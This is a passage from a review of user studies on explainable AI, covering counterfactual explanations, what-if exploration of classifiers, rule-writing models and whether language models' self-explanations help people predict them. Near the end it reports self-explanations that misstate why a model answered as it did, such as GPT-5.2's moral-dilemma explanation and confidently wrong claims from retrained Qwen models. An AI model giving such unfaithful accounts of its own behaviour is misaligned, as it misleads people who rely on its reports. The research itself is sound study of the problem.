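Wang and Yin's familiar and unfamiliar tasks also differed in their data and models. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) removed that difference by relabeling SafeLimit as an app called ChemSafe. The records and the logic stayed the same, but the columns had names such as "occupational exposure limit" and "PNEC rating", and the output was whether a chemical was safe to handle.

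In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 cases with the app's output and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation. They rated how helpful each explanation was and then predicted the output for 16 new cases. They were right 66 percent of the time about alcohol and 56 percent about chemicals, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (p < .001) but predicted the app's output no better with them (p = .71).

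The counterfactual and causal explanations may have been too similar to produce a difference. Celar and Byrne left out the numbers for continuous features. In the counterfactual version, Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and in the causal version, she was under it "because she drank few units". Both show the direction in which alcohol changes the output, but neither gives the amount at which it changes. Warren and colleagues' explanations did give such an amount, which may be why they found a trend in favour of the counterfactual version.

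No group went without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help more when the subject is familiar. People may have done better on alcohol only because they already knew something about it. We can estimate how much that knowledge helped from a later experiment with 184 other people, in which Celar and Byrne reversed every output and explanation, so that the app put sober people over the limit and drunk people under it. People who relied only on their own beliefs would get wrong exactly the cases they would have got right before, so their scores with the two versions of the app would average 50 percent. The amount by which the average exceeds 50 percent roughly measures what people learned about the app.

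| Subject | Normal app: correct (%) | Reversed app: correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 66 | 42 | 54 |
| Chemicals | 56 | 52 | 54 |

By this estimate, people learned the same amount about both apps, enough to score about 4 points above guessing. Their beliefs about alcohol raised their scores by 12 points when the app matched those beliefs and lowered them by 12 when it did not. The estimate is crude because it assumes that people learn as readily from an app that contradicts their beliefs as from one that matches them. But it supports the suspicion that familiarity helps people mainly by letting them guess from common sense. After 16 cases in which the app got alcohol backwards, most people still expected it to be right. They were also more confident about the reversed alcohol app than about the reversed chemical app, even though they predicted it less accurately.

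### Deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne suspected that counterfactual explanations would be more useful to people making their own decisions, because people often plan what to do next by thinking about what they might have done differently. In another experiment, 173 people saw the same 16 explained cases, then imagined that each new record described them and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. The researchers scored the answers by whether they agreed with the app, although people were making their own decisions rather than simulating the app's.

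People who had seen counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often than people who had seen causal ones (p = .03). But this advantage came only from cases the app would approve, where they were right about 15 points more often. On cases the app would reject, they were right about 8 points less often, so they were more willing to approve in both kinds of case.

A general increase in willingness to drive explains most of the pattern. On the new cases, half of which were safe, it produced a net gain of 3 or 4 points. If more of the cases had been unsafe, the same willingness would have made people's decisions worse. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome, but this does not fit the design very well, because the new cases had no explanations and both groups had earlier seen explanations of good and bad outcomes. When they repeated this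 experiment with the reversed app and 186 people, the kind of explanation made no significant difference.

### Predicting an outcome or diagnosing its cause

The wording of a counterfactual explanation seems to matter little. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai, Keane and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of how an outcome could have been different with "prefactual" explanations of how it could be different in future. For example, a farmer might read that grass growth would have been higher if there had been more rain, or that it will be higher if there is more rain. The first experiment used a simulated app for dairy farms. The second set the same kind of task on an alien planet, where participants had no prior beliefs about grass growth. The two experiments had 243 participants in total.

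Both kinds of explanation helped equally. The task made more difference. People were better at diagnosis, where they saw the outcome and inferred whether a cause was present, than at prediction, where they saw the causes and inferred the outcome. Prediction may be harder because it requires weighing all the causes together, while diagnosing one cause may require knowing only the direction of its effect. A person who has learned the direction of each column's effect from a set of counterfactual explanations could therefore do well at diagnosis and still predict the app poorly. Similarly, Arora and colleagues' workers could change a classifier's output without being able to guess it. Dai and colleagues also measured satisfaction and confidence, but because the system was simulated, their results have the same limits as those for SafeLimit.

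### Explaining large errors in sales forecasts

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, used a model trained on real data. It used 45 columns to forecast monthly sales at stores belonging to Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. The forecasts were accurate overall, but about 4 percent had large errors, and analysts at the company wanted to know why.

The explanations listed the five columns that LIME scored as most important for a forecast. For each column, a program tried many other values and kept those that would have brought the forecast reasonably close to the real sales. The display gave a "reasonable range", the average of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation, and showed whether sales rose or fell with that column. In one example, a store had 2,014 square metres of floor space against a reasonable range of 972 to 1,725, and its staff hours, advertising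 costs, transactions and headcount were also above their ranges. The reader could see that the model had failed on an unusually large store. This is a looser kind of counterfactual explanation that gives a range for each column instead of one complete altered record. It does not show how many of the five columns would have to change.

Of the 75 participants, 44 saw these explanations. They answered two questions about whether a forecast would have a large error and one about how to change the input to avoid such an error.

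| Question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Large error or not, first forecast | 84.1 |
| Large error or not, second forecast | 84.1 |
| How to change the input | 75.0 |
| Average | 81.1 |

Lucic and colleagues describe the first two questions as forward simulation, but people were predicting when the model would fail, not what it would output, because an error is the gap between the forecast and the real sales. Predicting failures is arguably more useful to an analyst. The scores are hard to interpret because the 31 people in the control group did not answer these questions, which early testers had found confusing without an explanation. Those who answered had the explanation in front of them and could compare each value with its range. The test therefore shows that most people could read the display, but does not measure what they learned about the model.

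Reading the display correctly would not make someone good at spotting errors in practice. Across all the forecasts Lucic and colleagues checked, all five values fell outside their ranges in 48 percent of those with large errors and 24 percent of the others. If 4 percent of forecasts have large errors, then the share of large errors among forecasts with all five values outside their ranges is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.48}{0.04 \times 0.48 + 0.96 \times 0.24} \approx 0.08$$

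An analyst who expected a large error whenever all five values were out of range would be wrong about 92 percent of the time. The program also needs the real sales figures to calculate the ranges, so the method can explain errors only after they happen.

People who saw the explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why the model makes large errors. They did not trust the model more, and they were no more willing to use it. This is a better result than in the alcohol experiments, where people preferred counterfactual explanations that hardly improved their predictions. But the ranges only weakly separate large errors from ordinary forecasts, so some participants probably overestimated how well they understood the errors.

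## Letting people try their own inputs on tabular systems

In what-if exploration, people change an input value themselves, see the new output and choose what to try next, as Arora and colleagues' workers did with hotel reviews. A ready-made counterfactual explanation instead shows them one change that a method has picked. Someone with the invented census record could set "married" to "never married", see whether the output falls to "below", then restore the original value and try a shorter working week. People can test whatever puzzles them most, but they can also waste trials on columns that don't matter. When Rizzi and colleagues interviewed process analysts about explanation plots, the analysts wanted what-if support added to the plots. Two early experiments gave conflicting results on whether exploring helps people understand a system.

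### "What if" compared with "why"

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) compared four types of explanation for a system that inferred a person's activity from numerical readings. To see how the types differ, suppose a system reports "exercising" whenever the pulse is above 100, and the current pulse is 120.

| Type | What the person learns |
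|---|---|
| Why | The output is "exercising" because the pulse is above 100 |
| Why not | The output is not "resting" because the pulse is not 100 or lower |
| How to | To get "resting", the pulse would have to be 100 or lower |
| What if | The person enters a pulse of 90 and sees "resting" |

More than 200 people saw examples of what the system did, with explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood it. "Why" explanations led to the best understanding and made people trust the system more. People given "why not" explanations understood it less well but still adequately, while those given "what if" explanations did poorly.

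The invented example suggests a reason. The first three types all state the threshold, while the what-if trial shows only that it lies somewhere between 90 and 120. Finding it to within about one beat takes five more trials, each halving the remaining range. The person has to think of doing this and then remember the number. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) report a similar memory problem in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. In a pilot study using diabetes records with only numerical columns, 80 students struggled to recall thresholds and apply them to new records. The researchers switched to income data, where most columns are categories.

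### A university admissions algorithm

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, got a much better result for exploration. Their algorithm, a linear model, sorted applicants to a master's program into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using 15 columns such as test scores and grades. They trained it on 100 made-up student profiles that two of them had labelled by hand.

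They divided 199 crowd workers among five groups of about 40. The control group saw only a list of the columns. The other four each used an interface that was static or interactive, and closed or open. The static closed interface showed 20 profiles with the algorithm's decisions. The interactive interfaces let people change any value and watch the decision update, for as long as they liked. The open versions also had a bar chart showing how the weighted columns added up to the decision. This chart is similar to a feature attribution, but it showed the model's real weights.

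Everyone then answered 12 questions of three types:

- Five asked for the algorithm's decision on a profile, or which of three applicants had the best chance. The first kind is forward simulation.
- Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, for example a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score.
- Three asked what would happen if a column with a hidden name rose, for example from 40 to 70.

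The last two types are close to counterfactual simulation. Hiding the names was a sensible precaution, because a label like "Unnamed Attribute 1" keeps people from relying on what they already believe, such as that better grades help an applicant.

The table below gives each group's average score and the time it spent on the interface and the questions together.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Gain over control (points) | Minutes |
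|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | | 4.8 |
| Static, closed | 5.18 | +4.6 | 5.9 |
| Static, open | 5.97 | +11.2 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, closed | 6.94 | +19.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, open | 7.50 | +23.9 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces significantly improved understanding, but their regression table doesn't support this for the static closed interface, whose gain of 0.55 questions is little more than one standard error. They also report that interactive interfaces had an advantage of 2.06 questions over static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. Both figures seem too high, because they fit the group averages only if the static baseline includes the control group, which saw no decisions. Comparing each interactive interface with its static counterpart gives an advantage of about 1.6 questions, or 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly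 8 to 19 points. The interactive interfaces took a little over four minutes longer. By the same method, open interfaces had an advantage of about 0.7 questions over closed ones.

A gain of 14 points is still large by the standards of this literature. People in the interactive groups also felt that they understood the algorithm better, whereas the bar chart raised scores but not confidence. Neither feature affected trust, and no interface moved average trust by more than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Some participants commented that they disliked the idea of a machine deciding who gets into graduate school, however well they understood the algorithm, and some distrusted the hidden columns, which may explain why trust did not change.

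### How much of the gain came from exploring

Mindlin and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues never measured what people would have guessed beforehand, and so cannot credit the interfaces with the improvement. This seems too harsh, because random assignment should have spread good guessers evenly across the groups. The control group's score was also probably not much better than chance. If each question about alternative changes offered two options, as the published example does, random guessing would give 4.2 to 4.7 correct answers on average.

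A more serious concern is that people may have been able to use the interface while they answered. The paper says participants explored first and took the survey afterwards, but it also describes the time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interface was still available, people in the interactive groups could have typed in a profile and read off the decision, which is a form of leakage. They can't have done this consistently, since the closed interactive group got only 58 percent right. But looking up two answers each would have been enough to produce the interactive groups' whole advantage.

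The extra time matters too. Participants with static profiles could have studied them for longer but didn't, so exploring may have helped partly by keeping people interested and partly by showing them more outputs. To separate the effect of choosing inputs from that of seeing more outputs, an experiment can pair each explorer with an observer who watches the same trials without controlling them. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses this design with a simpler system, a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. It concludes that learning depends on a close link between people's own tests and the results, but that choosing tests is not enough without a good search strategy.

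### Why the two experiments disagree

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study could run as many trials as they wanted. Lim and colleagues attached their explanations to examples of the system's behaviour, which probably left participants less room to explore. With only one or two trials per example, a person can confirm a hunch but can hardly search for a threshold.

The admissions algorithm was also easy to explore because it was linear. Raising the value in a column by a given amount changed every applicant's score by the same amount, so what a participant learned from one applicant held for the rest. Seven of the 12 questions asked about the effect of changing a column, which a what-if trial shows directly. Cheng and colleagues report only total scores, so their participants may have improved mostly on those seven questions and much less on the ones about whole profiles.

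Exploration worked in the experiment with fifteen columns, which should have made it harder, so the number of columns doesn't explain the disagreement. But people need to know which columns to vary, and often they don't. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) counted how often people exploring a model changed variables that had no effect on the output. They made 5.68 such changes on average with a SHAP display and 3.00 with an interface built around a causal model of the variables. In the admissions experiment, familiar column names and unlimited time would have made wasted trials matter less.

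### Two columns that matter only together

Many classifiers are nonlinear, and changing one column of their input at a time can mislead even a careful person. For example, an income classifier might give these probabilities of "above" for four versions of one record.

| | High school | Bachelor's |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Married | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A person starts with the unmarried high-school graduate, whose output is "below". They change the marital status, see "below" again, and change it back. They then change the education and still see "below". If the display shows only the category, they will conclude that neither column matters. Changing both would flip the output, but they will never find this out by changing one column at a time from the same starting record.

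To measure the interaction, they need all four outputs:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability, the first number in each bracket is 1 if the person is married, and the second is 1 if they have a bachelor's degree. In the example, $I$ = 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.35. It would be zero if the effects of the two columns added up. The original record supplies one of the four outputs, so the user needs three trials. They can still change one column at a time if they keep the first change when they make the second.

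That is cheap for one pair, but the person doesn't know which pair to test. With $n$ columns of two values each, checking every column and every pair around one record takes

$$n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

trials. Three columns need 6 trials and 15 columns need 120. At five seconds a trial, 120 trials take ten minutes, which is as long as Cheng and colleagues' closed interactive group spent on exploring and answering combined. If each column had five values instead of two, the total would be 1,740. All this covers one record, and the interaction may be different for another.

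*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* includes this difficulty in its design. Participants work with a machine that switches on either when any one of the right objects is present or only when all of them are. Four objects give only 16 combinations, but testing objects one at a time still fails under the second rule if two or more are needed, because the machine never switches on. The paper finds that a good search strategy matters most under this rule.

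### Choosing questions instead of inputs

A compromise is to let people choose what to ask and have the program run the trials. Mindlin and colleagues tested this with income records and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and in which one column's effect can depend on another. People predicted the income category of some records with no help, studied other records with the model's outputs and explanations, and then returned to the first records to predict the model's outputs. One group picked questions from a list, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report. The answers included LIME weights, anchors, counterfactual explanations, and the results of changing a single column, such as whether a major investment gain would switch the prediction.

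People who chose their own questions predicted the model better than the other group did (p = .004). Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the first group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the second about 65 percent of the time. Both groups had access to the same explanations, so the advantage must come from choosing them or from seeing them a few at a time. Because everyone had explanations, the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations themselves helped.

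The analysis also leaves out 93 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues had added a meaningless column called "Work Life Balance" and removed anyone who used it to justify their final predictions. They meant this as an attention check, but it also removes people who paid attention and learned the wrong thing. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which is somewhat reassuring.

The 15 people who improved most asked for more one-column what-if results than the 15 who improved least. They typically asked which columns mattered most and then examined them one by one, while those who improved least more often went straight to the what-if results. This fits the idea that people need to know what to vary, though keener participants may simply have asked more and better questions. Both groups rated the what-if results the least useful type of answer.

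### Exploration inside larger tools

More recent experiments have mostly put exploration inside dashboards and chatbots, which makes it hard to isolate its effect. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a model that forecast bike rentals, with plots of how each column affected the forecast. Half could also question a chatbot that had access to the model, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers removed both aids before the test so that nobody could look up an answer. People answered about 48 percent of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and the two groups did not differ. But with 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of almost 0.9 standard deviations or more, and participants made little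 use of either aid.

People can also misread the results when they see every value a column could take. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people studied curves showing how a credit model's output would change if one column took other values and the rest stayed fixed. Each curve is in effect a full set of single-column trials. Some interviewees used its shape to judge how important the column was to the current decision, which it doesn't show, and a dashboard or chatbot with further explanations did not reliably correct them. In the later online experiment, people got better at recognising such unsupported conclusions when a chatbot told them what the curve could not show and then gave them an explanation that could.

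He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, included a group without explanations. They asked 306 people to judge loan applications with 11 columns, first alone and then with a model's advice. Some people had a dashboard of five tools, one of which let them change the applicant's details and see the new output. Others used the same tools through one of three chatbots. The experiment didn't test whether people could predict the model. People took 22 minutes without explanations, 34 minutes with the dashboard and 45 to 62 minutes with the chatbots. Neither the dashboard nor the chatbots made people's final decisions significantly more accurate.

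People given the dashboard or the chatbot also gave in to the model more often when it was wrong. When people had started with the right answer and the model disagreed, those without explanations kept their answer 57 percent of the time. Those with the dashboard kept it 29 percent of the time, and those with a chatbot built on GPT-4 only 11 percent. He and colleagues suspect that using the tools made people overestimate how well they understood the model. Because all five tools came together, it is unknown how much the what-if tool contributed. Cheng and colleagues found no such effect on trust, but they asked people how much they trusted the algorithm and never gave them advice to accept or reject.

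## Rules in plain English and language models' own explanations

The dashboards and chatbots in the exploration studies mostly gave people weights, curves and trial results, and left them to work out how the classifier behaves in general. A language model can describe that general behavior for them. *MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) presents a language model that takes a classifier's outputs and writes a rule in English. Hong and Roth tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict those models. Both kinds of explanation did little to help people predict the model. Other language models improved much more with self-explanations, but largely because the explanations contained facts that help anyone answer the question.

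### One rule for a group of records

MaNtLE takes about ten records with the classifier's outputs and generates an if-then rule, such as one saying that people whose degree is not a high-school diploma seldom earn 50,000 dollars or less. Menon and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 invented tables, each paired with a rule that described it. To explain a new classifier, the best version of MaNtLE generates rules starting from each column and keeps the one that best fits the outputs. Its rule has therefore been checked against the classifier's outputs, whereas GPT-3's accounts of a review detector it could not inspect were only plausible guesses.

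Unlike an anchor, a MaNtLE rule describes a group of records and may have many exceptions. Words such as "seldom" or "certainly" indicate how often the rule holds. These words were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.78 between a word's strength and how often the rule held. But MaNtLE rarely combined two conditions, so it would have difficulty describing a classifier that depends mainly on the combination of being married and having a degree.

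### Twenty-three people predicting an income classifier

In the human study, 23 crowd workers predicted the outputs of classifiers that used five columns of the census data. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, they made predictions before and after seeing explanations, for both new and altered records.

| Test | Explanation | Before (%) | After (%) | Explanation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
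| Forward simulation | LIME | 60.0 | 56.9 | −3.1 |
| Forward simulation | Anchor | 67.7 | 63.8 | −3.9 |
| Forward simulation | MaNtLE | 66.1 | 67.7 | +1.6 |
| Counterfactual simulation | LIME | 71.5 | 67.7 | −3.8 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Anchor | 63.1 | 55.4 | −7.7 |
| Counterfactual simulation | MaNtLE | 53.8 | 60.8 | +7.0 |

MaNtLE was the only method after which accuracy rose, but none of the six effects is clearly different from zero. The percentages are consistent with 13 sessions of ten predictions for each row. If that is right, the 7-point gain is nine more correct answers out of 130, and the 1.6-point gain is two more. If scores varied as much as in Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' test, which also had ten items, the margin of error on each effect would be about 8 points.

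Menon and colleagues emphasise a different measure, how often a worker's score improved. Scores rose in 46 percent of cases with MaNtLE, 19 percent with anchors and 15 percent with LIME, and fell in 19, 31 and 38 percent. The researchers prefer this measure because the groups started from different levels, but those differences affect it too. In the counterfactual test, workers who saw MaNtLE's explanations started barely above guessing, so they had the most room to improve, and they still finished below those who saw LIME's. The MaNtLE percentages correspond to 12 improvements and 5 declines in 26 sessions. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14 percent of the time.

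The study also tested MaNtLE under favorable conditions. Workers in a pilot had trouble interpreting words like "seldom" and disliked uncertain rules, so Menon and colleagues replaced the words with percentages and used only rules with a stated confidence of at least 85 percent. These changes made the explanations clearer, but the study doesn't show how well people would do with the lower-confidence rules MaNtLE also writes.

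Another 25 people, all with at least some university education, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Their average overall preference was 3.44 for MaNtLE, 3.28 for anchors and 2.16 for LIME. They liked anchors nearly as much as MaNtLE, even though in both tests the workers' accuracy fell after they saw anchors. Hase and Bansal's students had rated LIME highest, but all had taken a course in computer science or statistics, which may have made LIME's weights easier to read.

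### Programs that applied the rules

Menon and colleagues' main claim is that MaNtLE is 37 percent "more faithful" than LIME and 11 percent more than anchors. These figures come from a program that applied each explanation mechanically to records from three tables (income, re-arrest and travel insurance), not from the human participants.

| Explanation | Outputs matched on the records it was based on (%) | Outputs matched on new records (%) |
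|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53 | 51 |
| Anchor | 65 | 60 |
| MaNtLE, best version | 72 | 55 |

These are averages over the three tables and four kinds of classifier. The claim concerns the middle column, which measures how well an explanation fits outputs the method has already seen. Anchors did better than MaNtLE on new records, which are closer to what people face in forward simulation.

The program's results can't confirm the human ones either, because the explanations were different. In the program's test, each method could query the classifier at most 15 times, while LIME normally uses about 5,000 variations for tabular data. In the human study, LIME and anchors had their full number of queries.

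### Predicting GPT-4 from its own explanations

MaNtLE is separate from the classifier it explains, whereas a self-explanation comes from the same model as the answer. Researchers disagree about how well self-explanations reflect the way the model reached its answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

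The researchers chose 50 questions and altered each in seven ways. In the first round, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the altered one. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had to guess every time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no", and explained that Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose and would probably get damaged. In the altered question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. This removes only some of GPT-4's reasons, so a reader still has to guess which ones the answer depended on.

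| How the question changed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Reversed premise, as with the Oscars | 36 | 40 |
| Added facts | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Stronger or weaker quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

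Overall, accuracy was 2 points higher with explanations. Judging by the percentages, each altered question probably got one answer per round, so the gain would be seven more correct answers out of 350. Even if only a tenth of the answers had changed between rounds, the margin of error would be about 3 points. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, some of the gain could also come from answering the questions a second time. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as language models, which overstates the result for people.

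People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, far more than their accuracy did. Their written reasons suggest how this could happen. An explanation helped when it gave a criterion that also settled the altered question, but sometimes it gave a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

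### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, which they call judges, on a much larger set of questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. It made little difference whether GPT-4 and the other models they studied wrote their reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards.

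These gains can't be compared with the 2 points for people, because the judges could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a mistake. The figures show how much this matters in one condition, where the judges saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and predicted its answers to questions that GPT-4 had also written.

| Judge | Explanation shown | Questions answered (%) | Correct, of all questions (%) | Correct, of those answered (%) |
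|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 56.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 91.4 | 80.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9 | 80.9 | 88.1 |

Most of the gain came from the judges guessing more often, and their guesses became only slightly more accurate. If they had guessed on every question and gotten half of the skipped ones right, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33 for the weaker judge and about 7 instead of 15 for the stronger one.

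That is still more than people gained. On questions of this type, people were right less than half the time, with or without explanations. The questions may have suited language models better than people, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to write follow-up questions whose answers it could confidently guess from the original answer.

The judges are also poor substitutes for people. On questions both had answered, a judge and a person gave the same prediction about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if both guessed at random. Showing the explanations did not increase this agreement.

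### Words, sentences and reasoning

Hong and Roth (June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the exact answer each model would give to a second question about the same passage. Because the predictor was a language model, the results show how informative an explanation can be to a capable reader, but not what people would do with it.

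An attribution method based on SHAP scored the parts of the passage, and a fixed template reported the highest-scoring word, the highest-scoring sentence or both. The next table gives the explanations' effects in percentage points, based on 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Whole sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
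| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

According to the published instructions, GPT-5-mini received the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage. The gains were large because a quoted sentence or a line of reasoning gave it some of the passage's content. For example, one model reasoned that Arthur Woolf patented a steam engine in 1805, not 1804, which reveals much more than a single word such as "Arthur". Anyone who reads this reasoning can answer a second question about the date of the patent, whichever model they are trying to predict.

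The choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, the highest-scoring sentence added 16.9 points, while a random sentence from the passage added only about 4.5. But many unanswerable questions in this dataset closely resemble answerable ones, so the sentence that settles the first question may often settle the second too.

The benefit of sentences also depends heavily on the reader. Naming the most important word after the sentence cut the gain for Llama roughly in half, even though GPT-5-mini still had the whole sentence. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the sentence added only 3.9 points, while reasoning still added 17.9.

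Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. The student then answered new questions using the passage but no explanation, much as people do in forward simulation. Training on the highlighted sentences made almost no difference, while training on reasoning improved the student's imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. A student can therefore learn something from reasoning that carries over to new questions, though this may partly be how to read a passage carefully.

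### One model's reasoning used to predict another

Hong and Roth also showed GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a second model's answers. This reasoning should be of little use if reasoning helps mainly by revealing the tendencies of the model that wrote it, but it should work nearly as well as the second model's own reasoning if reasoning helps by supplying facts about the passage.

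| Model to predict | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 | +22.8 |
| Mistral | +16.3 | +18.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen | +20.1 | +21.8 | +22.3 |

A model's own reasoning was the most useful in every row, adding 21.5 points on average, compared with 19.6 for another model's reasoning. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from information that other models' reasoning also supplied. Some of this information could be about habits that all three models share, but most of it is probably about the task.

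If a model usually answers correctly, its self-explanation could help others predict its answer by giving a sound argument, even if that argument had no influence on the answer. To measure what an explanation reveals about one particular model, researchers need to compare it with an equally good explanation from another model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison with larger models and mostly with tabular data, including the census data. The altered inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two columns. Self-explanations from 18 models raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The predictors, again language models, were given both records in full, so a missing passage can't explain the gain.

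The researchers then swapped in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. They measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. Depending on the family of models, self-explanations gave 30 to 36 percent of the possible improvement, and other models' explanations gave 28 to 33 percent. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage appeared in all five families, so it is probably real, but here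 too another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of a self-explanation.

Self-explanations can also mislead. Mayne and colleagues found that, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after being given the explanation in 6 to 15 percent of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

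The gains do not appear on every task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models' explanations of their behaviour in transcripts, using five language models as predictors, and found no gain over the transcript alone. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

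## How results differ between text, tables and images

On a simple average, feature attributions helped people more on tables than on text. The table below lists experiments that measured people's predictions of a system with and without explanations. "People" is the total number of participants across all types of explanation. For the 2018 Anchors experiment, the table uses the rough figures given earlier for predictions after one explanation. Those figures assume that students would have guessed right on half the records they skipped. Where a name has two effects, the first is for forward simulation and the second is for counterfactual simulation.

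| Data | Experiment | People | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Effect of feature attributions (points) | Effect of other explanations (points) | Balanced by model correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | Hase and Bansal | 29 | 63 | LIME +1.0 | Anchor +1.7, prototype +3.7, decision boundary −1.9, composite +3.8 | Yes |
| Text: product reviews | Novoa-Paradela and colleagues | 241 | 70–76 | SHAP −0.5 | Frequent words −3.4, GPT-3 text +0.4 | No |
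| Text: human or ChatGPT | Schoenegger and colleagues | 36 | 69–76 | SHAP +2.3, LIME −9.7 | Anchor +0.5 | Unclear |
| Text: hotel reviews, BERT | Arora and colleagues | 173 | 57 | LIME −0.7, integrated gradients −0.5, student's coefficients +3.4 | Coefficients with cue words −1.4 | Unclear |
| Text: hotel reviews, linear model | Arora and colleagues | 173 | 53 | Coefficients +1.4 | | Unclear |
| Text: questions to GPT-4 | Hong and Roth | 28 | 61 | | Self-explanation +2.0 | Unclear |
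| Table: income | Hase and Bansal | 29 | 71 | LIME +11.3 | Anchor +5.0, prototype +1.7, decision boundary +5.3, composite +0.3 | Yes |
| Table: income | Menon and colleagues | 23 | 54–72 | LIME −3.1, −3.8 | Anchor −3.9, −7.7; MaNtLE +1.6, +7.0 | Unclear |
| Table: income | Anchors experiment, 2018 | 26 | 54 | LIME +12 | Anchor +18 | No |
| Table: re-arrest | Anchors experiment, 2018 | 26 | 71 | LIME +6 | Anchor −9 | No |
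| Table: admissions | Cheng and colleagues | 199 | 43 | Chart of weights, about +6 | Trying own inputs, about +14 | Unclear |
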